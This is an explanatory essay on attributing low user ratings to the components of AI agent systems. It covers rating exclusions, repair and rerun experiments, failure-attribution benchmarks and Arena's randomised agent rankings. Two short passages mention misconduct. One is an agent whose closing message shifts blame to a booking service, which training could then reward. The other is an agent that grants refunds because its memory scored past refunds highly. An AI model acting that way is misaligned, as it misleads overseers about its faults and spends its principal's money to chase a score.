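Sellers complain that Amazon applies the rule inconsistently. The seller who started the first thread had used Buy Shipping, and the buyer complained that the carrier had left the package in the rain. Amazon's system automatically closed the seller's removal request. That may have been consistent with the rule's wording, since the package was neither late nor missing, but it is hard to see what the seller did wrong. In *Address Undeliverable Negative Feedback Strike-Through*, a seller describes a one-star review in which the buyer wrote only that the package was undeliverable. The review seems to fit the rule, but the seller says that several appeals received only standard replies. A moderator later sent the case for review.

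Other sellers complain of the opposite mistake. In the thread about a rival's struck-through feedback, the first writer says Amazon crossed out complaints about orders the rival had never sent, and asks how the rival managed it. Another says Amazon excuses sellers whose used goods arrive broken or incomplete. A third blames an automated system, and a fourth suspects the outcome depends on who you know at Amazon. These accusations, often made by competitors, don't show how often Amazon makes either mistake or whether anyone is exploiting the rule. One critic admitted to reading the rival's comments only after posting, and then decided Amazon had been right to cross them out.

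### An example with 100 low ratings

For an AI agent, the value of an exclusion rule depends on how well users identify the cause of a problem. Suppose a company has 100 low ratings of its booking agent, 40 caused by the booking service and 60 by the model. The form asks for a reason, and the company excludes every rating where the user names the service. Users name it in 28 of the 40 cases it caused and, wrongly, in 6 of the 60 the model caused.

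| | Service at fault | Model at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User names the service, so the company excludes the rating | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Rating stays in the model's record | 12 | 54 | 66 |

Before the exclusions, 40% of the low ratings in the model's record were misattributed. Afterwards, 12 of the remaining 66 were, or about 18%. The exclusions also removed six valid complaints about the model.

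In general, if s is the share of low ratings that the service caused, t the share of those in which users name it, and f the share of the model's faults for which they wrongly name it, the misattributed share after exclusion is

$$\frac{s(1-t)}{s(1-t) + (1-s)(1-f)}$$

If t and f are equal, this comes out as s, the share the company started with, so the rule only throws away data. The exclusions help only if users name the service more often when it is guilty than when it is innocent. With the same 100 ratings, different behaviour would give these results:

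| Situation | Service named correctly | Service named wrongly | Misattributed share left | Valid complaints lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 28 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 18% | 6 |
| Most users don't know the service exists | 10 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 36% | 6 |
| The agent tends to blame the service | 28 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 29% | 30 |
| The company excludes only comments entirely about the service | 20 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 26% | 3 |

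In the third situation, the company loses half of the valid complaints about its model, even though the misattributed share falls to 29%, from 40% with no rule. An agent can cause this through its own closing message, and training on the remaining ratings could reward it for doing so.

Exclusions can also make comparisons between models fairer. Suppose a second model handles the same number of bookings and also causes 60 low ratings, but its users encounter the unreliable service less often, so the service adds only 20. The first model has 100 low ratings and the second has 80, although they are equally good. If users of both models blame the service for low ratings at the same rates as before, excluding those ratings leaves 66 and 60, which reduces the unfair gap from 20 ratings to 6.

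### A rating form for the travel-booking agent

The company should first ask the traveller, "How was your booking?" and save the answer as a rating of the whole agent. The next screen could show a short record of the date and price limit the traveller gave, the flight the model chose, the time it sent the order, and the booking service's reply. Fixed software rather than the model should write this record from the logs, because the model would be describing its own part in the failure. The record must include details that could count against the model, such as the date it sent to the service. Otherwise, the record may protect a careless agent from blame.

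A question about what went wrong can then follow. Its options should describe events a traveller could notice, such as "It chose a flight I didn't want", "The payment failed" or "It took too long". If the options named the harness or the inference provider, travellers would only be guessing. "Bad booking" would be ambiguous in the same way as "poor route", because it could mean a poor choice of flight or a failed purchase. Travellers should be able to say that they don't know, and to pick several reasons so that they can report problems with both the service and the model.

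The timing of questions can separate some components without requiring the traveller to tell them apart. If a question about the chosen flight appears at the confirm button, the booking service can't affect the answer because it hasn't done anything yet. The answer still covers the model, the search tool and the harness together. A second question should come after the ticket arrives. Some faults appear later, as when a traveller discovers at the airport that the ticket is for the wrong day, so a message after the trip would catch complaints that an immediate question misses.

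Few travellers would want to fill in three forms for one flight, so the company could ask everyone the overall question and ask a random sample the rest. The sample should include satisfied travellers, because otherwise the company would correct misplaced blame but not misplaced credit. It should not rely on volunteers, because people who choose to answer extra questions may not be typical. On TripAdvisor, people who rate more attributes of a hotel also tend to give higher ratings, according to *How does the number of attribute ratings affect a product's overall rating?*

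If a comment seems to blame the wrong component, the company could show the traveller the relevant line of the record and invite them to add to the comment. This would avoid asking people to take back something they believe, which was one reason people refused in the Reputation Agent experiment. The company should also keep the original comment so it can see how much its prompt changed what the traveller said.

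The hardest question is who should decide which ratings to exclude. Uber supplies the navigation and matches passengers on shared trips, and it decides which complaints about these services count against drivers. It tells drivers that it removes ratings based on excluded complaints from their average, but not whether it counts those ratings against its own software. When Amazon crosses out a complaint about its own delivery, it publicly accepts the blame, which gives it a reason to exclude ratings sparingly. An AI company that makes the model but not the booking service has a reason to exclude more, because blaming a low rating on the service improves the model's score.

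The company could limit this conflict by writing the rule before it sees the ratings and applying it equally to every model it compares, including competitors' models. It should move an excluded rating to the record of the component blamed instead of deleting it, and let the booking service dispute the decision. Publishing the model's score with and without exclusions would show how much the rule changes it. Logs can help the company rely less on travellers' opinions, as when Arena separates model errors from environment errors, but somebody still has to decide how to classify each error.

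An outside auditor should check a random sample of both the ratings the company excluded and the ratings it kept in the model's record. Checking only the exclusions would reveal valid complaints that the company had thrown away, which were 6 of the 34 exclusions in the example, but would miss the 12 ratings that it wrongly kept. For each sampled rating, the auditor needs to see what each component did in the session as well as what the traveller wrote.

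## Finding the component at fault from logs and repairs

A traveller can only report the problems they noticed. If the model sent the wrong date to the booking service, or the harness dropped the price limit from the context, the evidence is in the logs. A developer can get from one bad rating to its cause in five steps:

1. Record everything. For each call to the model, the log should hold the full context, the output, the model version, the settings and the inference provider. For each tool or service, it should hold the request, the reply and the time taken.
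2. List the steps that might have caused the problem, such as a wrong date or an error code.
3. Repair one of them, by replacing a single component's output with a correct one and leaving everything before it unchanged.
4. Rerun the rest, so that the later components work from the corrected output.
5. Have people rate the new result. If it scores higher than a rerun without the repair, the repaired step contributed to the low rating.

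Reading the log only identifies components that might have caused the failure. For example, a log might show that the flight search timed out and that the model later ordered a ticket for the wrong day. If the harness retried the search and got the same flights it would have got without the time-out, fixing the time-out would not change the outcome, even though it looks like the more alarming error.

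### Repairs to an image-captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used this method on a system that wrote captions for photographs. It had three components, each of which passed its output to the next:

- The visual detector listed words for what was in the photograph, with a confidence score for each.
- The language model, a much simpler kind than today's, turned the words into 500 likely captions without access to the photograph.
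- The reranker compared the captions with the photograph and picked one.

The researchers ran the system on 1,000 photographs and paid online workers to judge the captions and make the repairs. Workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed captions that made no sense or read badly, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers then reran the system with these corrections, and workers rated the new captions.

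| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Improvement on the original | Cost of the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% | $1,600 |

The reranker mattered more than the detector, although the system's designers had expected the opposite. The reranker came last, so a better choice there went straight to the user, while a corrected word list from the detector still had to pass through the language model. Repairing the language model helped little because most captions with bad language had other problems too. Repairing the reranker could not help with 19.2% of the photographs, because most workers found no suitable caption among the top ten.

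The percentages show how much a human-quality version of each component would help, not each component's share of the blame. Perhaps nobody in 2017 could have built a reranker as good as a person looking at the photograph, so a developer choosing what to work on also has to estimate how much of each repair is achievable.

### Entangled components

Components are entangled when each one's output depends so much on the others that their faults are hard to separate. For example, one caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Any of the three components could have kept the blender out of the caption.

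A correct repair can also make the final output worse. In another photograph, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed it from the list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting the detector's words for activities led to captions such as "A woman holding an office", and the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. A fall that small could be chance, but the individual captions show how correct repairs can cause one.

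The same thing could happen to a booking agent. Suppose its flight search leaves out baggage fees, and someone has put an instruction in the harness to add $60 to every fare. A developer then corrects the search to include the fees. The agent now counts them twice, prices an $850 flight at $910 and rejects it for exceeding the traveller's $900 limit. If the developer judged the repair only by the next rating, the search tool would seem to have been fine before.

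To detect entanglement, a developer has to try repairs together as well as separately. In the captioning system, the three repairs made separately raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, or 27.5 in total, and all three together raised it by 29.1. On average the effects nearly added up, even though they didn't for the teddy bear. Three components allow eight combinations of repaired and unrepaired parts, and five allow 32, so a developer investigating a single rating would normally test only the components they suspect.

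Nushi and colleagues designed their method for systems in which information flows one way, which makes it harder to apply to agents. An agent's model reads each reply before choosing its next action. Repairing its third action may therefore change the actions that follow, and the rerun may have no step corresponding to the one where the original run failed.

### Predicting faults in voice assistants

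A voice assistant turns speech into text, works out what the user wants, and then answers or calls another service. Companies that ran these assistants had too many failures to repair each by hand, so they trained programs to predict the faulty component from the logs.

Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017), in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, looked for dissatisfaction in Yahoo Japan's assistant by finding requests that users had repeated in slightly different words. One of the assistant's developers examined 1,000 examples. In 38.7% there was no error, such as when someone asked for today's weather and then tomorrow's. Speech recognition was at fault in 31.7%, language understanding in 17.3% and the wording of the reply in 5.1%.

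The researchers then trained a program to make these distinctions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its fault labels that were correct with the share of actual faults it identified, was 0.67. A version without evidence about particular components, such as the speech recogniser's confidence, scored 0.51.

Rephrased requests were a biased sample of failures. Speech recognition caused 57% of the errors among them, but only 12% of all errors in another assistant that Sano and colleagues cite. They concluded that users tried again when the assistant misheard them, but gave up when they learned it couldn't do what they asked. Users also seemed to give up when an outside service failed, since such failures caused under 1% of the errors among rephrased requests. The researchers left these failures out of the prediction task, partly because no component of the assistant caused them. A travel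 company that studied only rephrased requests could therefore miss an unreliable booking service.

Amazon's system covered all of an assistant's traffic in eight languages. In *FPI*, Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues (2022) used about 11.5 million requests that annotators had marked as correct or as failing at one of five stages. If several stages had failed, annotators blamed the earliest one from which the assistant hadn't recovered. For example, if the assistant transcribed "garage door" as "garbage door" and then found no such device, they blamed speech recognition. This rule assigns each failure a single cause by convention. Under it, the detector would be at fault in the blender example, although the captioning study found that, on average, repairing the reranker helped more.

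Using only the conversation, including the turns before and after the request, the system achieved an average F1 of 40.3%. Adding the components' logs raised this to 51.4%, and further training raised it to 53.5%. Amazon reported that the final system reached 92.2% of human performance, but the human standard was a single non-expert annotator with a low average of 57.4%. Both were scored against labels from other annotators, whose disagreements a highly trained annotator had settled. The system's and the annotator's averages include requests with no error, which were easy to recognise. On the five kinds of error alone, the annotator averaged about 51% and the system about 45%.

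A later Amazon project tried to use dissatisfaction to improve one small part of an assistant, the models that decide whether a request is about books, shopping, video and so on. In *Self-Healing Through Error Detection, Attribution, and Retraining*, MacLaughlin, Rumshisky and colleagues first used a program to predict which exchanges had left users dissatisfied. They removed those that the topic models hadn't handled, then adapted Khaziev and colleagues' system to find exchanges where a topic model was at fault. To avoid wrongly blaming a topic model, they used only cases where the system's confidence was at least 90%. In many topics, about 85% of these attributions were correct, but they covered only about 16% of the topic models' errors.

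The researchers added these cases to the training data for nine topics. F1 rose significantly for five of them, by 3.1% on average, and fell for the three where the system was worst at attributing errors. When the researchers instead added the same number of unsatisfactory exchanges regardless of cause, F1 fell for seven of the nine topics, including general media, where it dropped by 21.9%.

### Reading the logs of AI agents

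Most recent research on language-model agents looks for a single decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Experts read each log and marked the decisive step and the agent that took it. Algorithms designed the teams in 126 of the runs, which average nine steps, and people designed the team in the other 58, which average 51.

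Researchers report two scores. Step-level accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the right step, and agent-level accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. Suppose a search agent acts at steps 4, 9 and 15, and its decisive error is at step 9. A method that names step 4 has the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the two scores don't always move together.

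Agent-level accuracy is easier to achieve than step-level accuracy. The longer runs involve five agents, so a random guess at the agent would be right about 20% of the time, compared with about 2% for a random guess at one of 51 steps. Each agent is a role, such as web searcher or programmer, with its own model, instructions and tools, so even correctly identifying the agent may not tell a developer which of these to fix.

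*RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) improved step-level accuracy by having language models check each other's reasoning. One model, the judge, reads the log and proposes a decisive step. Three evaluators then check whether that step was really a mistake, whether it was the earliest one that mattered, and whether correcting it would have saved the run. The judge reads their criticisms and tries again until the evaluators are confident enough or the rounds run out. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised accuracy on the shorter runs from a previous best of 38.10% to 51.59%, and on the longer ones from 18.20% to 27.59%, which is still only 16 of 58 runs. Analyzing a run of about nine steps cost roughly 12 cents and took under 16 seconds.

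The best results found for 2026 come from Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method starts at the visible failure and works backwards through the information each step used, to separate the original mistake from later steps that only passed it on. They report beating the previous best step-level accuracy by 4.40 points on the shorter runs and by 3.45 points on the 58 longer ones, a difference of two runs.

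Newer models still often fail to find the fault just by reading the log. *ReCast* (2026) had three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, go through each run step by step. They found the labelled step in about 30% to 32% of the shorter runs and 17% to 21% of the longer ones, well below what Zhu and colleagues achieved with an older model and a more careful procedure.

Some of these "wrong" answers may be reasonable. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 failed runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepted its decision to start by writing code. When language models tried the task several times, their answers covered many of the experts' different views. A benchmark with one correct answer per run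 would count most of those answers as mistakes.

Labels can also make a method look better than it is. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in the data they examined. In most of their own set of 596 failures by customer-service agents, the agent had stopped while the goal was still within reach, and the labelling convention places the fault at the step where it stopped. Only 66 of the failures (11.1%) had a step that demonstrably put the goal out of reach, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

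Researchers can avoid arguments over labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run up to some point and then inserts a fault, a method that has produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. *AgenTracer* used replays and inserted faults to train a small model that outperformed much larger ones on Who&When. But the faults researchers choose may not resemble those that users encounter.

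Letting the judge investigate also seems to help. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges on failed programming tasks, where either the agent or the task could be at fault. A judge that could run the code and its tests agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.833 against 0.929, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. A company that used a weaker judge to decide which ratings to exclude would discard some low ratings that its model deserved.

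### Rerunning an agent with one change

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a developer can't tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or just happened to accompany it. To find out, the developer has to change the suspected cause and run the agent again.

Agents behave partly at random, so a rerun may succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements for it leads to success. If an agent would succeed on 10% of reruns anyway, testing five useless replacements gives a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one success, and so of wrongly counting the step as responsible.

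Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for luck with a placebo, a rerun from the same point with the agent's original action:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes with the new action}}{k} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{k}$$

They ran each version five times, so k is 5. If the new action leads to four successes and the original to one, the causal repair is 60 percentage points.

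Their agents worked in a simulated online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. Another model read each failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The researchers selected 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from on their own. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with an average causal repair of 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so choosing the last step, a shortcut that works on many labelled datasets, did not work here.

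Canale and Soulis caution that a repair can succeed even if it isn't made where the problem began. For example, an agent might find an outdated refund policy at step 5 and pay the wrong amount at step 30. Correcting the payment repairs the run, but if the search tool ranked the old policy first, the next customer will have the same problem.

A rerun is also misleading if the restored session differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments in a simulation where tools failed at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the simulation's place in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that too removed every difference. The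 final outcomes happened to be unaffected, but anyone who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the error.

Repeating a single decision may be enough to identify a fault in the harness. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that checks whether information in the model's context was missing, degraded, buried or polluted. When the log doesn't make this clear, the system edits the context at one decision and tests the effect, because a full rerun is expensive and may diverge for unrelated reasons. In the travel example, a developer could restore the missing price limit at the moment the model picked a flight. If the model stays under $900 in repeated trials with the limit but not without it, the harness was at fault. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it removed Claude Code's instructions line by line, but measured the effect across whole sets of tests.

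### Causes that a log leaves open

Sometimes two faults are each enough to ruin a result. Suppose the model orders a ticket for 15 May instead of 14 May, and the booking service then fails to issue it. Reruns might give these ratings:

| | Booking service still fails | Booking service works |
|---|---|---|
| Date still wrong | 1 star | 1 star |
| Date corrected | 1 star | 4 stars |

Neither repair helps by itself, so testing one component at a time would make it seem that neither is at fault. Under the definitions that Zhu and colleagues use, the wrong date would be a "trivial" fault, because the run would have failed even with the right date. But the date matters as soon as the service recovers. A developer who sees two plausible faults in the log should therefore repair them together before ruling out either.

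A fault inside a third-party service is harder to investigate because the agent's log shows the service's reply but not what happened inside the service. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a failed booking is traced to the message "service unavailable". The service might have been overloaded, or it might have blocked the agent deliberately and given a vague reason. A developer can replace the reply with a simulated success, which would show how much the failure hurt the rating but not why it happened. Sending the same order to the service's test version, if it has one, or comparing other customers' orders from the same minute would reveal more about the cause. Rerunning the real purchase could charge the traveller twice.

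The log may also contain a real fault that the traveller didn't care about. Perhaps the flight search failed once and recovered, while the two-star rating was about the price. An automated check would find the error and could easily attribute the rating to it. A component can also be at fault when the log shows no error. In another of Qian and colleagues' examples, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent immediately gives a refund, because its stored memories include high scores for earlier refunds. The customer may well be delighted. No step has failed, so a search for failures would find nothing, and nobody would examine the memory that prompted the refund.

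This is why people need to rate the repaired result as well as the original. Most research on agents checks only whether the task succeeded, which would miss a rude message or an unnecessary wait. The original traveller is the best judge but can't forget the first booking, so a developer will usually need other people. They should see the original, the placebo rerun and the repaired version unlabelled and in random order. Even then, someone who isn't trying to get to Lisbon may forgive a failed booking more easily than the traveller did, so the differences between their ratings of the three versions are more useful than the ratings themselves.

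## Estimating each component's contribution from many ratings

Rerunning a session can explain one failed booking, but a company choosing between two models needs to know how they compare over thousands. Suppose it has models A and B and booking services X and Y, and counts a session as a success if the traveller gives a thumbs-up. The true success rates are:

| | Service X | Service Y |
|---|---|---|
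| Model A | 80% | 50% |
| Model B | 75% | 45% |

Model A is 5 points better than B whichever service handles the booking, and X is 30 points better than Y whichever model places the order. But the company launched A in the month it signed up X, so 90% of A's sessions use X and 90% of B's use Y. A's raw score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%, and B's is 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 45 = 48%. Of the 29-point gap, 24 points come from the services:

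$$77 - 48 = 5 + (0.9 - 0.1) \times 30$$

As with the two kettles, more ratings wouldn't remove this error.

If the company tosses a coin to choose the service in every session, A scores 65% and B scores 60%, and the gap is the true 5 points because the choice of service doesn't depend on the model. If the company also chooses the model at random, fussy travellers and awkward routes will spread evenly across both models too, even though nobody recorded them.

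A company that recorded which service handled each booking can also correct for the service's effect in its old data by comparing A with B separately among X's bookings and among Y's. Here, A and B differ by 5 points in both comparisons. This works only if A's and B's travellers were otherwise alike, which old data can't guarantee. For example, the company may have offered A to business customers first.

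If the models had chosen the services themselves, the company should randomise the model and let it choose, so that the test measures its choices as well as its other work. Suppose A picks X in 90% of sessions because it checks failure rates, while B usually picks Y because Y comes first in the list. A then deserves credit for the whole 29-point gap, and assigning the service by coin toss would remove 24 of those points from the measured gap. Running both experiments would show how much of A's lead comes from choosing well.

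### Scoring models, tools and frameworks together

Some companies have votes on which of two agents did better, instead of a success rate for each session. In 2024, Yekollu and colleagues set up the first version of Agent Arena, which collected these votes. They treated an agent as a combination of a model, tools and a framework. A framework is a software library, such as LangChain, that connects the model to the tools and handles much of what a harness does. One of their examples is an agent that summarises earnings reports using GPT-4o, a PDF reader and LangChain.

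The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula would give that agent a single score. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, extended the formula to give each component its own. The derivation is short:

1. Assume that an agent's strength S is the sum of its components' scores, S = θ(model) + θ(tool) + θ(framework).
2. Put these sums into the Bradley-Terry formula where the single scores used to be. The chance that agent 2 beats agent 1 then depends on S₂ − S₁.
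3. Write each vote as a row of numbers x, with one column for every component in the competition. Enter 1 for each of agent 2's components, −1 for each of agent 1's, and 0 for the rest. Multiplying each column by its component's score and adding up gives S₂ − S₁.

The result is

$$P(\text{agent 2 beats agent 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x^\top \theta}}$$

and logistic regression finds the scores θ that best fit the votes. For example, two agents might have these scores:

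| | Model | Search tool | Framework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Agent 2 wins about 55% of the votes even though agent 1 has the better model. If both agents used the same search tool, agent 1 would win about 62%. A ranking that listed these agents under their models' names would put the models in the wrong order. Both agents use the same framework, so its score cancels out and a vote between them gives no information about it.

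Only differences between the scores of components of the same type are meaningful. Every agent has a model, so adding 1 to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged. A reader therefore can't use the table to compare a model's score with a search tool's.

LMArena's (now Arena's) *Agent Arena* came with 2,000 real comparisons between agents, which is a small number for estimating each component's contribution. If those comparisons covered 20 models evenly, each model would appear in 200, and the margin of error on its win rate would be about 7 percentage points either way, even before anyone tried to separate the model's effect from that of its tools.

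The same formula can also remove the effects of things that aren't components. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment begun in March 2026 that turns 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so a model was winning votes partly for another model's work. Arena added a column for each bias to the regression, which now estimates both separately from the models' scores.

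### Components that always appear together

Suppose model A runs only in framework F, which no other model uses. If the pair is worth 2 points, the votes fit equally well whether A gets 2 and F gets 0, both get 1, or A gets 10 and F gets −8. Each split adds up to 2 and predicts the same votes, so collecting more votes wouldn't show which one is right.

Regularisation adds a penalty for large scores. The program then minimises

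$$\sum_i \ell\big(\hat{y}_i, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_p$$

where the first part measures how badly the predictions fit the votes, ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the scores, and λ sets how much size matters. Angelopoulos and colleagues include the penalty to prevent overfitting and to make sure there is a single solution when votes are few.

With the usual p = 2, the penalty is the sum of the squared scores. Splitting the 2 points evenly gives 1² + 1² = 2, while giving them all to the model gives 2² + 0² = 4, so the program splits them evenly. This answer is unique, but it comes from the penalty, and it is wrong if the framework contributed both points. With p = 1, the other common choice, the penalty is the sum of the scores. Every split from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2 has the same penalty, so there is no unique answer, though the program will still output one of these splits.

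Regularisation helps with components that have few votes. If a new tool has won all three of its comparisons so far, the score that best fits the data is infinitely high. The regularisation penalty keeps the estimated score modest until more votes come in.

Overlap can also be missing between groups of models. If models A and B run only in framework F, and C and D only in G, votes can rank A against B and C against D, but they can't separate the difference between F and G from the difference between the two pairs of models. Running C in F as well would link the groups, but the comparison of the frameworks would then depend entirely on C's sessions, and it would be skewed if C worked unusually well or badly in F.

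When components appear together often but not always, a regression can separate their effects, but it needs more ratings. In the opening example, the correlation between having model A and having service X is 0.8, so the company would need about 1/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.8, times as many ratings to measure the gap between the models as precisely as it could with balanced data.

Public benchmarks have the same overlap problem. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) treats the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard as an observational comparison because nobody assigned the pairings of models and harnesses, although many models appear in several harnesses and many harnesses with several models. If developers mostly submit the pairings that work well, the leaderboard will understate how much a bad match lowers scores.

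*Agent psychometrics* (2026) separates the contributions of models and harnesses on the same benchmark using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and tasks' difficulties together. The data covered 38 models in 112 combinations, or about three harnesses per model. To check the method, the researchers compared its model scores with scores from runs in which every model used the same harness, Terminus 2. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.974. But the paper suggests that the correlation may be this high because there were so few harnesses per model, which gave the method a lot of freedom to fit each combination. The Terminus 2 runs were also in both sets of data. The check is therefore only weak evidence that the method can isolate the contribution of a harness that few models share.

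A benchmark can avoid the problem by running every model in every harness on the same tasks, as the Corral framework in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does. A company that relies on users' ratings can't do this, because a traveller won't book the same flight with every combination. Instead, it can randomly choose a model and harness for each session.

### Random assignment in the new Agent Arena

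Arena relaunched Agent Arena in June 2026 with a method it calls causal tracing. It dropped votes between pairs, and each user now works with one agent for the whole session. In its general form, the method works like this:

1. When a session starts, Arena draws each component from a list, independently of the others.
2. The session produces an outcome Y, such as whether the user approved the result.
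3. Arena compares sessions that had a given component with the average over all sessions.

The quantity it wants is the treatment effect of setting component *k* to option *t*:

$$\tau_{k \to t} = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\,Y(T_k = t) - Y\,\big]$$

T is the list of components in a session, and Y(Tₖ = t) is the outcome the session would have had with option *t* in place of whatever Arena drew. Q is the mix of components that serves as the baseline, usually an even one. No session reveals both outcomes. But with independent draws, sessions that got option *t* are on average like all the others, so the difference between two ordinary averages gives the same answer:

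$$\tau_{k \to t} = \mathbb{E}_Q[\,Y \mid T_k = t\,] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\,Y\,]$$

When sessions in the opening example are assigned evenly and at random, the average over all of them is 62.5%. Sessions with model A average 65%, so A's effect is 65 − 62.5 = +2.5 points, and B's is −2.5. The same ratings also give the services' effects, which are +15 points for X and −15 for Y.

In practice, some options come up more often than others, so Arena weights the sessions:

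$$\text{estimated effect of } t = A(\text{sessions with } t) - A(\text{all sessions}), \qquad A(S) = \frac{\sum_{S} wY}{\sum_{S} w}, \qquad w = \prod_{\text{components}} \frac{q}{p}$$

A(S) is the weighted average outcome in a group of sessions S, and w is a session's weight. For each component in the session, p is the probability that Arena drew it and q is its share in the baseline. If there are ten models and a new one gets 20% of sessions instead of 10%, each of its sessions gets half the weight, so the extra sessions don't skew the overall average. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, because the list of models keeps changing, and publishes a 95% confidence interval for each estimate.

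These weights don't correct for uneven pairing of models and services. In the opening example, each model and each service has half the sessions, so every weight would be 1 and the estimator would reproduce the misleading 29-point gap. A company that knows how often each *combination* occurred (45% for A with X, 5% for A with Y) can use those figures in the denominator instead and recover 65% and 60%. This doesn't work for a combination that never occurred.

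### The components Arena randomises

The formulas allow for any number of components, but in June Arena was evaluating only the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. It promised rankings of other parts of the harness "soon". On its help page, updated on 18 November 2026, Arena still describes sending each session to a randomly chosen model and ranking models as orchestrators, and it mentions no random choice of harness or tools. With one component, the estimator is the average outcome of a model's sessions minus the average across models.

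This is enough to protect the ranking of models from most confounding. Users don't choose the model, and Arena doesn't reveal the model's name even after they give feedback, so brand loyalty can't easily affect the result. But the experiment can't measure what the harness or the search tool contributed.

Users can rate one other component, the image model, separately. Since 21 October, Arena has asked users in some agent sessions to choose between two images, and it counts those choices in its separate image rankings. Users still approve or reject the whole session later.

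On 27 October, Arena began letting users connect their own accounts at Gmail, Google Drive, Supabase and other services that Arena doesn't control. Because Arena picks the model at random, someone with a slow database is equally likely to get any model, so the slow database doesn't favour one over another. But comparing sessions that use Supabase with those that don't would be misleading, because people who connect a database are doing different work.

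### Signals and results

Five signals made up the original ranking. Two were the approve button and the count of praise against complaints. Arena took the other three from how the session went:

- **Steerability** was whether the agent fixed a mistake to the user's satisfaction after a correction.
- **Bash recovery** was how many more commands the agent needed after a failed one. Bash is a text interface through which the agent runs programs.
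- **Tool hallucination** was whether the agent tried to call a tool that didn't exist.

Arena computes a treatment effect for each signal and averages them into one score, called net improvement. In results from 20 October 2026, these were some of the models that no cheaper model matched:

| Model | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | +20.35% | $6.17 |
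| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Max) | +5.13% | $0.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Low) | −4.80% | $0.01 |

In the first row of Arena's list, Claude Opus 5.5 did about 20 points better than the average model, averaged over the signals. This doesn't mean that users approved 20% more of its work.

Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reprint Arena's announcements, record a larger revision on 18 November. Arena renamed the ranking the Agent Arena Index, which now covers more than 10.9 million sessions, and added six narrower indexes for work, coding, chat, task outcomes, tool use and steering. It retired the tool hallucination signal because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. It also changed the scale, so October scores aren't comparable with current ones.

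With this many sessions, chance has little effect on the scores of models that have been in the ranking for a while. The remaining doubts are about what the score measures.

### Interactions with the harness and the task

The opening example has no interaction between components, since A leads by 5 points whichever service it works with. Suppose instead that model A succeeds in 70% of sessions in one harness and 50% in another, while B succeeds in 60% in both. Both models average 60% across the two harnesses. But a ranking made entirely in the first harness puts A ahead by 10 points, and a developer who uses the second would choose the worse model by following it.

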